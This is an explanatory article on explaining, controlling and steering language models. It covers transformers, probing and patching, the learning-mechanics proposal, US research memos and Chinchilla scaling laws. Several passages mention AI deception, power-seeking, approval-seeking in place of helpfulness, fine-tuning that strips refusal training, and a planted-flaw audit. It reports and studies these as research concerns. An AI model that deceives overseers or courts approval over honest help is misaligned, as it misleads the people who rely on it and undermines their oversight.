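# Explaining, controlling and steering advanced AI: the search for a fundamental science of what models can do

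## How a language model is made, and what it would mean to explain, control and steer it

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Running it repeatedly, and adding each chosen piece to the input, produces essays, computer code and mathematical proofs. Almost all such models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets these numbers, rather than engineers choosing them. It adjusts them step by step until the program predicts text well, and later until it gives the kind of answers its developers want.

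The training procedure works, but nobody can explain in detail why a particular trained network has the abilities it has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, calls this the interpretability gap, meaning the gap between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

### What people specify and what they leave open

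Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system down into four ingredients, all of which people write down explicitly:

- The architecture is a function f(x; θ), a fixed arrangement of simple operations that turns an input x into an output, given the weights θ.
- The data is a collection of examples. For a language model that mostly means text.
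- The task, or objective, is a number L(θ), the loss, which training tries to reduce.
- The learning rule fixes how the weights change at each step: θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old). The gradient ∇L gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The rule also covers the random numbers from which the weights start.

The people who run the training can record every weight, gradient and activation (a number that the network computes while it processes an input). Simon and colleagues therefore see complexity, rather than hidden information, as the obstacle to a theory. The four ingredients interact nonlinearly across a huge number of dimensions, and nobody has found a simple description of the data.

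The list does not include the algorithm that the trained weights carry out. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from image recognition. Some networks trained to label photographs came to identify fish partly by the human fingers around them, because fishermen hold up their catch for the camera. The researchers had specified the photographs, the labels and the loss. Training produced the finger detector, which lowered the loss. In *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that, unlike in ordinary software design, "you're sort of growing it."

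### One pass through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017. Suppose the input is "The capital of France is".

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an openly available model from Alibaba, the list has 3,584 numbers. Each position in the text has a residual stream, a running total that starts as this vector and that every later part of the network takes as input and adds to. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, and each layer makes two kinds of addition.

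Attention heads make the first kind, and they are the only parts that move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. At position i, it computes a score q_i·k_j/√d for each position j up to and including i, where d is the number of entries in q. It then converts the scores into weights a_ij that add up to one, forms the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j, multiplies that sum by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at i. If a head's weights at the word "is" fall mostly on "France", the head carries information about France to the position where the model makes its prediction.

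The second kind of addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "blue", but others respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which is one reason later researchers look for other units of analysis.

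After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. "Paris" gets the highest probability in a well-trained model, but any token could get it if the same architecture had random weights. Nothing in the description above is specific to geography, and it would be the same for a model that writes poetry or proves theorems.

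### Three stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. The loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, it contributes about 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9 it contributes about 0.11. The learning rule then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The loss has no separate term for grammar, capitals or arithmetic, but a network that predicts text about capitals well has to contain something that functions as knowledge of them, and pretraining favours weights that provide it.

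Fine-tuning continues training with the same learning rule on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that this stage mostly makes shallow changes to what the model learned in pretraining. For example, a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that the model kept the underlying abilities.

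In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics, from a check of the final answer. It usually applies to the whole attempt, including any chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer). Developers therefore specify what earns a high score, but not how the model should achieve it.

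### An ability that nobody programmed

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on the same construction. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists results as varied as a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours, and a method of multiplying matrices in which the number of operations grows as the matrix size to a power of at most 9/4.

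A capability is something a model can do reliably under stated conditions, and "solves open problems" is too loose to qualify. Figures reported about the release help define the capability more precisely. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. An explanation could try to account for a success rate on a described list of problems with a described amount of computing power.

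According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, around 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Such a check can settle whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but the proof does not show how the model's weights produced it. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but these describe the work in text and do not record the computation inside the network.

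### Three questions inside "why can it do this?"

Someone who asks why the model can prove theorems might want to know what computation produces the proofs. They might instead want to know why training produced that computation, when many other settings of the weights would also have lowered the loss. Or they might want to know which properties of mathematical text, and of the task of predicting it or earning a score on it, make the ability learnable.

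The fish classifier shows how the answers differ. Its computation includes a detector for fingers, which it could learn because the photographs showed fishermen's fingers alongside the fish. Why the classifier came to use fingers, rather than relying wholly on fins and scales, is harder to explain. Perhaps fingers were easier to detect early on, and once they had lowered the loss there was less pressure to learn anything better, but we would have to watch the training to know. A complete description of the finger detector would not include this history, and counting the fingers in the photographs would not show which layers detect them.

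Researchers have built largely separate fields around the three questions. Barez and colleagues devote a chapter each to circuits, learning dynamics and the attribution of behaviour to training data. They also explain why behavioural tests alone cannot establish how a model computes its outputs. Two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one robust and the other reliant on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

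### Understanding, control and steerability

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as more precise control. It is better to judge research on explanation and control separately, because in practice it often achieves one without the other.

Understanding a capability means being able to explain why a model has it. The explanation must predict new results, hold up when researchers intervene on the model, cover most of the behaviour and apply to other models. Control is the ability to bring a model's behaviour to a specified target, or within a bound, and keep it there. (In AI safety, "control" can also mean containing a model that nobody trusts, which is a different subject.) Steerability is how far and how precisely the behaviour moves in a requested direction without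 unwanted side effects. Researchers have also proposed formal measures of steerability. By these definitions, any one of the three can exist without the other two.

A user who types "answer in French" steers a model effectively without needing to know how it works. This does not give the user control, because the model may return to English after a later message or an odd document in the input. A hospital that uses a model to sort messages from patients can control the form of the answer with software that discards every output except "urgent" and "routine". This does not help the hospital understand the model or steer it towards either word.

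The least familiar case is understanding a model without being able to control it. Suppose that researchers trace exactly how a model completes "The capital of France is", and find that the attention heads involved are also used for every other country, as well as for rivers and currencies. Their explanation could be correct in every detail and still give them no way to change one answer without damaging many others. Real cases are less tidy, but Barez and colleagues conclude from the research so far that identifying a mechanism and confirming it by experiment does not automatically give researchers reliable control over the behaviour.

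### Probes, ablation and patching

The simplest tool for looking inside a model is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is a vector of activations and w and b are fitted to labelled examples. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the property is decodable from the activations.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. The model's written answers flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. A linear probe on its activations at layer 23 reached an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it scored a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge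 of the hazards but fails to act on it.

A probe cannot support that conclusion, because it detects only a correlation between activations and labels, and activations carry a great deal of information about the input that the rest of the network may never use. The probe may also pick up information other than what the researchers had in mind. In the triage data, 132 of the 144 hazardous cases were vignettes written by a physician, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that recognised only the source of the text would score about 0.83 on the pooled cases. The probe also did nearly as well at layer 3 (0.954) as at layer 23, so much of what it picked up may be superficial features of the wording. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists sensitivity to such quirks of the dataset among the standard caveats about probing, along with the risk that a score reflects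 the design of the probe rather than the model.

Better evidence comes from changing the activations and observing the output. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value, then see what the model can no longer do. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant called amnesic probing, in which researchers erase the information that a probe would read and check whether the model's predictions change. If they do not, the model was probably not using that information. This inference can be wrong because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one, and because setting values to zero can push the network into states that never occurred in training.

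Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Researchers run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save the activations. Then they run it on "The capital of France is", replacing the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that location carries information that decides between the two. A common measure of the effect is (D_patched − D_France) / (D_Italy − D_France), where D is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it shifts the answer completely. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the method reveals only what differs between the prompts. Both answers are cities, so the experiment cannot show where the model represents that the answer should be a city.

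Basu and colleagues also tried to use their findings to improve the model's answers. At layer 22, they shifted the activations of missed cases towards those of detected ones. This corrected 6 of the 79 misses but undid 6 of the 65 correct detections. A stronger shift at layer 23 corrected 19 misses and undid 4 correct detections, leaving about three quarters of the misses in place. The experiment does not prove that explanations are useless for control, because decoding information from a model falls far short of explaining a circuit. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) collects cases where interpretability has been useful, including a fine-tuning method developed from findings about internal representations.

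### Four tests for an explanation

An explanation of a capability should first of all predict results that were not used to develop the explanation. Being plausible is not enough. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an older language model, in which people gave the same pattern of activations dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Each interpretation fitted the examples it was based on, but using it to make predictions about new text would have exposed the problem.

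An account should also hold up under intervention, meaning that changing the part it names alters the behaviour in the way it implies. Comparing this effect with the effect of changing other parts matters as much as the effect itself. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a single attention head where an edit worked as well as fine-tuning the entire model. This would look like strong evidence that the behaviour resides there, but edits to several other heads worked equally well. Basu and colleagues found something similar in a second model, which has built-in medical concepts. Suppressing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed cases, while suppressing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26.

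Coverage is the share of the behaviour that the account explains. Researchers who trace circuits check whether the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour, and whether anything outside it matters. Average results can overstate coverage. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a circuit matched the network's average performance on a task but poorly predicted what the network did on any individual input.

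The last test is whether the same mechanism appears in other models, and researchers often skip it because it multiplies the work. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the vast majority of research on mechanisms had covered only three families of models by the start of 2025, one for images and two for text. Even two networks with the same architecture and training data can differ, because each starts from different random weights. The most direct check is to retrain the network from a different random start and look for the same mechanism. This takes minutes for a toy network, but outsiders studying a commercial model can't do it.

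## The arguments for and against a fundamental science of AI

Some researchers expect that explanations of individual capabilities will eventually rest on a general theory of how networks learn, much as explanations of particular machines rest on physics. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues set out a programme for building such a theory, which they call learning mechanics.

Mechanics is the branch of physics that works out how forces move objects. In training, the object is the network's full set of weights, which we can picture as a single point in a space with billions of dimensions. The gradient acts as the force, and the point settles where no small change would lower the loss. Simon and colleagues want to predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss at the end of a typical training run, without following every weight, much as physicists can explain the pressure of a gas without tracking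 any one molecule. Older learning theory consisted mostly of guarantees that hold even in the worst case, but real networks learn far better than those guarantees imply.

Simon and colleagues want the theory to have seven qualities:

- Fundamental: it starts from the training procedure itself. Researchers can make assumptions about the weights along the way, but they must eventually explain those too.
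- Mathematical: it makes unambiguous statements about quantities.
- Predictive: simple, repeatable measurements back up its claims.
- Comprehensive: it covers the training process, the network's internal representations and the final weights in one picture, though not in every detail.
- Intuitive: it is simple enough to take some of the mystery out of deep learning.
- Useful: it helps engineers to choose data and training settings, and gives safety research a firmer basis.
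- Humble: it is explicit about where it stops working. The authors expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks.

These qualities overlap with the four tests for explaining a capability, but the target is different. A theory could have most of these qualities and predict a model's loss very precisely without explaining how the model adds two numbers.

### What a theory would be good for

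The scientific case rests partly on history. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat and work, and the engines helped to motivate thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines. Aeroplanes similarly helped to motivate aerodynamics, which led to better aircraft and a better understanding of how birds fly. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of artificial networks will shed light on brains. These examples show that a technology can work well long before anyone has a theory of it. But a theory was eventually found in both cases, so they don't show how often that happens.

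The practical argument for a fundamental science of AI is that it could help engineers train better models with the same data and computing power. It could also reduce the trial and error in choosing hyperparameters, which are values, such as the learning rate, set before training.

On safety, Simon and colleagues argue that a technology is difficult to regulate if nobody can clearly describe it. They also think a theory could support mechanistic interpretability, which relies on several assumptions that researchers often leave unstated, including that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and that a circuit sits in an identifiable part of the network. The attention-head editing experiment described earlier suggests that the second assumption can fail. If a theory could predict when training produces a localised mechanism, researchers would know when it makes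 sense to look for one.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more urgent case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that developers who can't see why a model acts as it does can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. Testing a model from outside is especially poor at detecting deception, and Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Not being able to see inside the model also makes it hard to show that a danger is real, so the debate relies on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable.

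Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment. In an early exercise at Anthropic, one team planted a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, which is encouraging, although they knew there was a flaw to find.

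Amodei's scanner and learning mechanics are separate projects. Doctors use MRI machines without a complete theory of the brain, and a scanner for models might likewise work without a theory of training. Learning mechanics could also succeed without producing a scanner.

The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences is asking for work somewhere between the two. Its research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), which accompanies a call for proposals, compares the development of frontier AI to alchemy because researchers add data and computing power and hope that good properties emerge. Its research questions include why models settle on particular solutions when many others would fit the training data, which measurements taken in advance best predict later misbehaviour, and which interventions change what a model learns as well as what it says.

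For example, training that rewards helpful answers might teach a model to win the user's approval instead. The two tendencies look the same on familiar inputs, just as a detector for fingers and a detector for fish agree on photographs of anglers holding fish. They lead to different behaviour when the most helpful answer is not the one that would win approval. Schmidt Sciences wants to know what evidence would show that an intervention had changed the underlying tendency, not just improved behaviour on inputs like those in training.

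### What the US government asks for

The White House regularly tells federal agencies which kinds of research to favour when they draft their budgets. In its September 2025 memo for fiscal 2027, it listed "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" among its areas of emphasis. The list also included new architectures, methods that need less data, and security against adversarial attacks. Elsewhere in the memo, the White House asked for better ways to evaluate AI.

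These requests are missing from the next memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Russell Vought, the budget director, signed it in July 2026. They treat AI mainly as a tool for other sciences. A central priority is the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. They write that the mission should not crowd into areas of AI research where private capital is already abundant.

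They do keep a commitment to foundational mathematics and computer science, including optimisation, statistics and the foundations of data science, and they want foundational research to take a larger share of spending. An agency could still support learning mechanics under those headings, but it can no longer cite an explicit request for interpretability research. Some of the additions would suit slow theoretical work. Kratsios and Vought want more grants that last five years or longer, and easier access to advanced computing for students and small teams. They also want exploratory grants decided in under a month, and research into how best to fund science.

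Kratsios explains the concern about computing in *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report to the president published alongside the memo. Companies that train frontier models have supercomputers worth tens of billions of dollars, huge private datasets, and tens of millions to spend on recruiting engineers, none of which universities can match. Kratsios still considers academics essential because they work on future algorithms that companies have less incentive to pursue. He warns that this research will atrophy unless academics get access to resources on the same scale. He proposes partnering with industry, since he does not think the government should be "funding AI in the abstract". The report does not call for research on explaining AI models. It comes closest in a passage about mapping the brains of small mammals, which suggests that the animals' reward circuits could serve as a reference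 for designing more robust AI.

Simon and colleagues claim that nothing about the learning process is hidden, but university groups do not have the weights of the strongest commercial models. Amodei points out that many parts of interpretability do not need huge computing resources, which makes it a natural fit for academics. Academics who work on small models still need some reason to think their findings carry over to large ones.

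### Whether networks are too complex for a theory

The networks that theorists understand well are much simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues accept this and expect that building up to language models will take considerable time. They argue that the attempt is worthwhile because complexity is easier to overcome than not knowing a system's rules. In many complex systems, scientists have to infer the rules from observations, whereas in deep learning people write the rules and can repeat a training run with one thing changed.

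They also point to regularities researchers have already found. Mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly, and the mathematics becomes manageable in certain limits, such as infinitely wide layers. Simple laws describe how the loss falls as models grow. Researchers have learned to separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training. Finally, networks with different architectures or training data often develop similar internal representations. This last finding is encouraging for theory, because a property that many systems share probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. However, how similar two networks look depends on the measure of similarity, and Simon and colleagues list the choice of measure as an open problem.

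In the meantime, they expect partial theories to be useful, such as one that explains only how to set the learning rate. They compare this to the knowledge that matter is made of atoms, which supports sciences that never explain things atom by atom.

Another version of the objection is that the complexity lies in the data. A commenter raised it in response to *Quick Paper Review*, an essay critical of the proposal, posted on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. The commenter argued that deep learning theory is already sophisticated, so its failure to connect with the best language models suggests that theorists are looking in the wrong place. The commenter cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method can generalise well on completely arbitrary data. A model that does generalise must therefore be exploiting some structure that its training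 data shares with new tasks, and nobody has a good theory of that structure. Writing Ruby code is obviously closer to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but it is much less clear how to work this out from the loss functions for the three tasks.

The reviewer replied that the same theorems apply to the learner. A rock does not generalise, whatever data it gets, so the theorems give no reason to replace the theory of learning with a theory of data. The reviewer also asked why a theory of data would be more useful in practice. Simon and colleagues want both theories, and list the structure of natural data among their ten open problems. They seem right to want both, because the photographs alone do not explain why the fish classifier came to rely on fingers.

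People who care mainly about what models do may find this work too low-level. Simon and colleagues respond by comparing learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. The reviewer sees this as a large concession, because even a successful learning mechanics would offer no hope of understanding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, and auditors could not use it to inspect a model. The reviewer therefore thinks it would fall short of the "scientific theory of deep learning" in the paper's title. Simon and colleagues themselves write that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own. The two sides therefore disagree more about what to call the theory than about its scope, and they disagree much more about whether it will be useful.

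### Whether engineers need one

Researchers have worked on the theory of neural networks for decades. Meanwhile, engineers have built systems that write software and prove theorems, largely by trial and error. Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in everyday practice, but they expect this to change. Most major sciences took at least several decades to develop, and the successes of deep learning are recent. Those successes have given theorists new phenomena to study, and theorists can check their ideas with quick experiments. The field has also grown, attracting people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience.

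Proponents of a fundamental science of AI say some of its results are already useful. Scaling laws help companies decide how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. A theory of how training changes with a network's width lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Theory has also contributed to some newer optimisers (the rules that update a model's weights) and to methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.

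*Quick Paper Review* is unimpressed by the applications, arguing that the field has mostly explained phenomena people had already observed. The reviewer considers the rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones a notable exception, but thinks engineers could have found them by experiment or from a very simple model. The reviewer also reports that deep learning engineers say academic theories of this kind have not helped them with language models.

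Neither side has strong evidence about what happens inside the leading companies. The reviewer relies on private conversations, and a list of published techniques does not show how much engineers use them. But scaling laws are a weak example for the defence, because researchers found them by measuring models. The laws' exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as a model grows, so a theory of scaling should predict them. Simon and colleagues say that no existing theory can do this reliably in realistic settings. At present, the laws are stronger evidence of a pattern that needs explaining than of a successful theory.

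As a modest example of useful theory, the reviewer cites simple models of how a network can represent more features than it has neurons, which led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses in production. The mathematics was much easier than in most deep learning theory, which suggests that difficulty is a poor guide to usefulness. Simon and colleagues similarly advise beginners to value simplicity and insight over technical complexity. The reviewer concludes that the paper's case that some theory will exist is stronger than its case that the theory will be broad or useful. That seems fair, given what the theory has delivered so far.

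### Whether it would come too late

Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". In 2025, he was willing to bet on a reliable MRI for AI between 2030 and 2035, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Learning mechanics looks slower still, since Simon and colleagues expect their ten open problems to take about a decade.

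Amodei answers that the race is not all or nothing, because each advance makes it possible to find more problems. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though both it and Google DeepMind have since changed their interpretability research priorities. Amodei also argues that restricting sales of advanced chips to China could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to improve interpretability before they build the most powerful systems.

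A two-year delay might not be enough by his own dates. If very powerful AI arrives in 2027 and the scanner in 2030, the delay still leaves a gap of a year. The plan works better if powerful AI comes later than the earliest date he gives, or if an unfinished scanner can catch the problems that matter most. He recommends that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability in testing. He opposes making the scans themselves compulsory for now, because the methods are too immature to specify in law.

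### Whether it would speed up AI itself

If very powerful AI might arrive before people understand it, research that makes training more efficient could make that more likely. Simon and colleagues promise practical benefits including faster training and better performance from the same computing power, but they do not discuss this risk among the objections they answer.

Interpretability carries a similar risk. Amodei notes that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes work, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Better explanations would remove that barrier and let companies sell models for more purposes. Anthropic intends to use interpretability commercially, and Amodei tells competitors to invest in it too if they don't want Anthropic to have a unique advantage. Commercial use could bring more money into safety research, but it would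 also increase the rewards for building stronger models.

This matters less if the reviewer is right that theory has barely helped engineers, because then it cannot have sped them up much either. How much it matters also depends on the kind of research. A rule for setting the learning rate mainly makes training cheaper, whereas a test for hidden deception mainly helps people decide whether to release a model. Methods for controlling what a model learns, which Schmidt Sciences wants, are harder to classify, because a technique that reliably instilled honesty might work just as well for instilling skill at chemistry. Some theoretical work therefore looks safer to encourage than other work, but research that improves understanding can't be cleanly separated from research that improves capability.

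### Whether AI systems could do the science instead

One objection is that people need not develop a fundamental science of AI, because AI will soon understand itself better than they can. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is worth developing in the meantime because it is already useful. They also doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expect most breakthroughs during a transitional period to come from scientists working with AI. The reviewer finds this the weakest of their replies, largely because the theory's current usefulness is disputed.

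Events since April have weakened it further. OpenAI's October release showed how much new mathematics a single model can produce, and much of learning mechanics is mathematics. Its experiments should also be easy to automate. Kratsios observes that AI cannot make cells divide faster or hardware build itself overnight, which will slow its progress in many sciences. Experiments on small neural networks avoid this delay because they run entirely on computers. Learning mechanics may therefore be one of the first sciences that AI can largely do by itself.

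Even then, people might not understand the result. Kratsios expects future science to produce "knowledge that no single person fully grasps" and wants institutions that let people trust it anyway. That might be acceptable for a theory of materials, since engineers can test the materials. People could also test an AI-written theory of learning without following its derivation, by training new models and checking whether its predictions hold.

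Such checks are harder when the theory is supposed to establish that an AI system is safe. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in situations that testers cannot safely create, and then they have to rely on the reasoning behind the prediction. If only AI systems can follow that reasoning, people are depending on AI to judge whether AI is safe. Simon and colleagues similarly argue in their reply that some human oversight is necessary unless people are willing to let AI systems police themselves, and that a theory humans can read would give them a way to exercise it.

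## Scaling laws and the sudden appearance of abilities

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and amount of training data. Companies use these laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Simon and colleagues compare them to Boyle's law for gases and Ohm's law for electric current, which also began as measured patterns.

However, a law that predicts a model's loss does not also predict its abilities. Loss falls smoothly as models get larger, but some abilities seem to be missing from every model below a certain size and present in the models above it.

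### The formula and the experiments behind it

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. These two terms are power laws, so doubling N always shrinks A/N^a by the same proportion, which depends on a, and doubling D always shrinks B/D^b by a proportion that depends on b.

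Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the formula's five constants to the measured losses, using a measure of error that keeps a few outlying runs from dominating the fit. They also estimated the best way to use a computing budget without relying on the formula. In one version, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed budgets. The lowest loss at each budget came from a model of intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones were trained on too little text.

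All the methods Hoffmann and colleagues used suggested that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended that a tenfold increase in computing power should go mostly towards size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and did better on a large range of tasks. That computing power was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets, so the method had succeeded over a long extrapolation.

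### What the refit changed

The constants in the published formula turned out to be wrong. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 of the runs from a scatter plot. They read each model's size and computing budget from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. Their paper, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), reports that the original formula fitted these runs badly.

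| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The published uncertainties were also far too narrow, and would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. The paper also rounded b to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

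The refit also removed a contradiction within the paper. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the methods that did not rely on the formula, but the formula with its original constants implied about 70. With the corrected constants, the formula agrees with the rest of the paper.

### A worked example

For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the refitted formula gives:

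- floor: 1.8172
- size term: 482.01 / (7 × 10^10)^0.3478 ≈ 0.0815
- data term: 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0752

The predicted loss is about 1.974. Doubling the parameters (N) would lower it by 0.0175, and doubling the training tokens (D) would lower it by 0.0168. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so either change would double the computation. Doing both would quadruple the computation and lower the loss to about 1.940. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.4%.

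The two reductions in loss are almost equal, as we should expect when compute is well balanced between parameters and tokens. With the original constants, doubling the tokens would reduce the loss by 0.0255 and doubling the parameters by only 0.0178, which would have suggested shifting compute from parameters to tokens.

The formula is not accurate enough to justify this much precision. The standard error on the floor alone is 0.03, which is larger than the gain from either doubling. Errors in the floor largely cancel when we compare two similar models, but they matter a great deal when we estimate how much improvement is left. Chinchilla is 0.157 above the floor in the refit and 0.227 above it in the original.

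The shape of the formula is also open to question. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, argue that it has little theoretical support, and they got more accurate fits by training a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D. *Skaling* (2026) keeps a formula but couples the two terms, so that the value of extra data depends on model size. On one large set of training runs, this cut the error in extrapolating to bigger models by about two thirds, but it hardly helped with the most distant extrapolations.

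### Explanations that start from the data

Many theorists trace the power law to the data. Photographs of faces, for example, vary mostly in a few broad ways, such as the lighting and the angle of the head, and then in a great many finer details. The spectrum of a dataset lists how much the data varies along each independent direction, from largest to smallest.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) worked out the consequences for models simple enough to solve exactly, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. A model with N parameters captures roughly the N largest directions. If the variation along the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i^(1+s), the total variation the model misses is proportional to 1/N^s. A limit on the number of training examples has the same effect, so a and b should both equal s.

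In the image experiments, switching datasets or adding noise to the pictures changed the exponent a lot, but merging the labels into broader categories did not. This makes sense if the spectrum of the inputs sets the exponent. It is less clear that the argument carries over to language models, which learn their own features during training.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a method for adding numbers, and a model either has it or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first. If the k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then a model with the first n quanta still does badly on a share proportional to 1/n^α.

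If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the size exponent a equals α. When data is the limit, the model can't learn rare skills because they appear too seldom in a small dataset. If the model needs some minimum number of examples of each skill, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), so the data exponent b equals α/(α+1). The data exponent should therefore always be smaller than the size exponent.

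Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show the mechanism. It mixes 500 tasks, each of which requires the network to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contain an odd number of ones. Task frequencies follow a power law, so some tasks are much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different points, and the average loss over all 500 tasks fell smoothly.

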